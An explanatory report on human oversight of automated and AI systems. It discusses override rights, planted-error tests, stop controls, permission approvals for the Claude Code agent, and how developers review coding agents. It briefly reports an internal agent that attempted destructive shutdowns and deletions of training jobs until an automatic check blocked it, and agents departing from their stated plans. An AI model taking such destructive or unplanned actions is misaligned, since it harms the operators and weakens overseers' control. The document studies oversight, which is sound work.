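The simplest measure is to let overseers override the system without asking permission or facing a penalty. This makes them more likely to be both allowed and willing to act.

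Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, illustrates why overseers need more than permission to override a system. Software compared welfare recipients' reported income with their tax records and produced debt notices. Staff had to validate the notices and in theory could reject them. According to the European briefing, many let them through without a proper review, because management's targets rewarded the number of notices issued. An employer who wants staff to reject faulty outputs has to remove such targets as well as provide a way to override the system.

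Letting overseers override the system also leads to more bad overrides. Punishing each bad override would deter good ones too, but an employer can look at an overseer's results over many cases. Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving hiring managers more feedback on the people they hire, or limiting their discretion, especially for managers who make the most exceptions. An employer could also limit discretion by type of decision. A reviewer who is good at spotting mistaken identity but bad at predicting reoffending could keep the power to correct identity errors but not risk predictions.

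When there is no time to discuss a case, an overseer should be able to act first and explain later. American nuclear plants have such a rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), enforced by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In an emergency, a plant may depart from its technical specifications without the NRC's prior approval if it must act immediately to protect the public, according to the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants*. At minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure, according to the NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*.

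An employer could sensibly copy that condition for an AI system. The person who gives approval should be on the same shift, not in another organisation. An overseer who sees that software is about to send 5,000 customers the wrong bill could cancel the run with a team leader's agreement and write two or three sentences about it that afternoon. The explanation has to be short, or staff will find it as tedious as Allegheny's staff did. The main risk is that people will start calling every disagreement an emergency.

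### Time to look, and what to look at

Limiting the number of cases per hour gives overseers a chance to notice errors. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science checked test answers that an AI system had graded. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants wanted a clearer idea of their role, insight into how the AI graded, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other overseers.

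The researchers did not compare different speeds, so their workshops can't show what the right limit is. The staff time a limit requires is easier to work out. Checking 1,000 answers takes about four hours at 15 seconds each and more than 33 hours at two minutes each. An employer who won't pay for the extra hours can have people check fewer cases but check each one properly.

Overseers might also do better if they decide before they see the system's answer. In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made their judgments worse, particularly if they saw it before making their own. Deciding first means doing the whole task by hand, which loses most of the time that automation saves, so it makes more sense for a sample of cases or the most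 serious ones.

Explanations are easier to provide but can make decisions worse. The European briefing describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of machine recommendations. When a recommendation was wrong and came with an easily understood explanation, clinicians chose the right treatment less often.

### Planted errors

Airport security software sometimes adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a bag to test whether staff are paying attention. An employer can test the people overseeing an AI system in the same way, by inserting outputs that are known to be wrong and cancelling them before they take effect.

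An employer can test overseers by planting errors in the scripts and counting how many they catch. The result is easier to interpret than an override rate because the employer knows how many errors it planted. Planting errors may also keep overseers alert, because someone who never finds an error has little reason to keep looking.

The test needs some right answers mixed in, or an overseer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. With so few errors per person, someone who catches 12 of 20 could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 36% to 81%, so the results are more reliable for a team than for one person. Using them to discipline individuals would create another quality score, with the problems that Facebook's moderators had.

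### Overrides as fault reports

An employer can use overrides to find faults in the system, as Wikipedia's developers used editors' objections to ClueBot. An employer that ignores overrides may miss these faults, and its overseers may lose interest.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students. Each week, the tutors read at least five anonymised conversations and commented on the assistant's behaviour. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them affect students, and used them to update the assistant only once.

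The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments mattered. The researchers then changed the interface. Tutors liked being able to choose which conversations to read and share examples with one another, but they were still unsure whether they were having any effect. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't make up for the lack of a connection between what overseers report and what the system does. The study covered only eight tutors on one course, but Allegheny's staff had similar complaints.

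An employer could send every override to an engineer, who would reply that the fault is fixed, that the system was right, or that nobody is sure yet. This would take time, much of it spent on false reports. In the example with 50 errors, 19 of the overseer's 39 overrides are mistaken. Sorting overrides by reason would help, because a real fault tends to produce many similar overrides, whereas an overseer's mistakes are more scattered.

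### The right to stop the system

If a system is getting every case wrong, overriding one case at a time won't work, because an overseer who can reverse two decisions a minute can't keep up with software that makes a hundred. The overseer also needs the power to stop the system, which the AI Act will require for high-risk systems.

A stop button helps only if the overseer understands what the system is doing and is watching it. The European briefing cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had too little training and information about the software and struggled to override it, and two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver was looking at a television show on her phone.

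Stopping can also do harm, as it did when the operators at Three Mile Island shut off the pumps. A welfare office that halts its software may leave people without money. The employer therefore has to decide in advance what happens during a stop. The welfare office could, for example, pay everyone last month's amount. If the fallback is safe, the employer could let any overseer pause the system for an hour and require a manager's approval for a longer shutdown.

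### Approving an agent's requests

An AI *agent* is a program that plans a task and carries it out with tools, such as by editing files and running commands on a computer. Its overseers are often its users, and many of them have ample authority over what it does. Software developers, for example, can usually refuse any action a coding agent proposes without giving a reason, but they still miss most of the actions they should refuse.

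The best current figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask permission before many of its actions, and users approved 97% of these requests. That rate alone is weak evidence, since most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

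| | Dangerous commands stopped, of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Anthropic's automatic check | 937 (89.0%) |
| Either of them | 943 (89.6%) |

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. A cap on requests per session might help, but not by much, because even fresh testers missed about five out of six. Testers caught only six dangerous commands that the automatic check had missed.

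Anthropic has since made the automatic check, called auto mode, the default for most individual and team users. It lets safe actions through and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Many users had already stopped reviewing requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the permission checks.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, because auto mode makes its product more convenient. The testers worked in a test environment and might have been more careful if their own code had been at risk. The company also does not report how often the automatic check stopped safe commands in the experiment, which is half of the information required to calculate the net benefit. Even so, the bias would have to be very large for a safeguard that scored 13.6% to be a good one.

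Auto mode also changes when people have to pay attention. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. The user then takes over when something unusual is happening, perhaps after hours of not watching. A summary of what the agent has tried would probably help them more than another request to approve a command.

Users seem more willing to disagree with plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since a user may reject a safe plan because they want something else. But plans come up less often than commands, and reviewing one means deciding whether it matches what they want done, which users understand.

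### Reviewing an agent's work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. The developers set limits in advance, for example by listing files the agent must never delete. They also worked out a plan with the agent and reviewed its work at the end, but rarely watched it while it was running.

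Few could read all the code an agent produced, so they used shortcuts:

- They treated the plan as a true account of what the agent had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the code "looked legit". Another developer insisted on reading and approving every line, because colleagues relied on them to know how the code worked. Corrections created more reading, since an agent that fixes one problem may also change something else.

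These shortcuts are reasonable responses to having too much code to review, and some are safer than others. Passing tests are useful evidence if a person has checked that they cover what the customer needs. If the agent wrote the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. A plan is weaker evidence, because an agent can depart from it. Software could list every changed file that wasn't in the plan, giving the reviewer a short list to start with.

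Dhanorkar and colleagues note that their participants gave agents fairly small tasks, which made review easier. But Anthropic now promotes leaving agents to run for hours. A team could test how well its reviews catch defects by planting some in code it will never release. The study by Dissanayake and colleagues, which gave participants silent defects, suggests that the results could be poor.

### Watching many agents at once

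In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Kai, a software engineer, describes running three or four sessions in parallel and checking in when needed. When the work affects other teams, Kai goes back to reviewing each action. Kai is one customer, whom Anthropic chose, but the rule is good because it reserves attention for mistakes that would hurt other people.

The number of agents that one person can oversee depends on how often each of them needs a decision:

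*agents per person = review minutes available per hour ÷ (decisions per agent per hour × minutes per decision)*

An engineer who has 40 minutes an hour for reviews and spends two minutes on each decision can make 20 decisions an hour. That is enough to oversee five agents that each need four decisions an hour, or 20 agents that each need one. An employer who assigns the engineer 20 agents that each need four leaves 30 seconds per decision, regardless of its policy on careful review. The limit on cases therefore has to apply to the total across all of a person's agents.

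Some mistakes happen too fast for an overseer to stop, however closely they watch. An agent inside Anthropic once tried to shut down processes on about two thousand units of the company's computing system, and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran. Actions like these need to be blocked in advance. The overseer also needs a single control that pauses every agent, because copies of the same model may make the same mistake in every session.

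Most of the design measures remain untested on people who supervise agents:

| Measure | How it would work with agents | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| No permission, no penalty | Refusals don't count against a team's output | Untested; authority alone did not make testers vigilant |
| Act first, explain later | End a session, then write a short note | Untested |
| Limit on cases | A cap across all of one person's agents | Indirect: testers caught less after 50 requests |
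| Planted errors | Harmless requests that look dangerous | Anthropic used them to measure vigilance, not to improve it |
| Overrides as fault reports | An engineer answers each refusal | Tutors missed such answers; nobody tested providing them |
| Right to stop | One control that pauses every agent | Untested |

A company with a few hundred developers could test several of these designs in a month. It could randomly choose which teams get a cap on requests and which get a reply to every refusal, then plant the same mix of dangerous and safe requests in every team. It would have to count the safe requests that people refused as well as the dangerous ones they caught.
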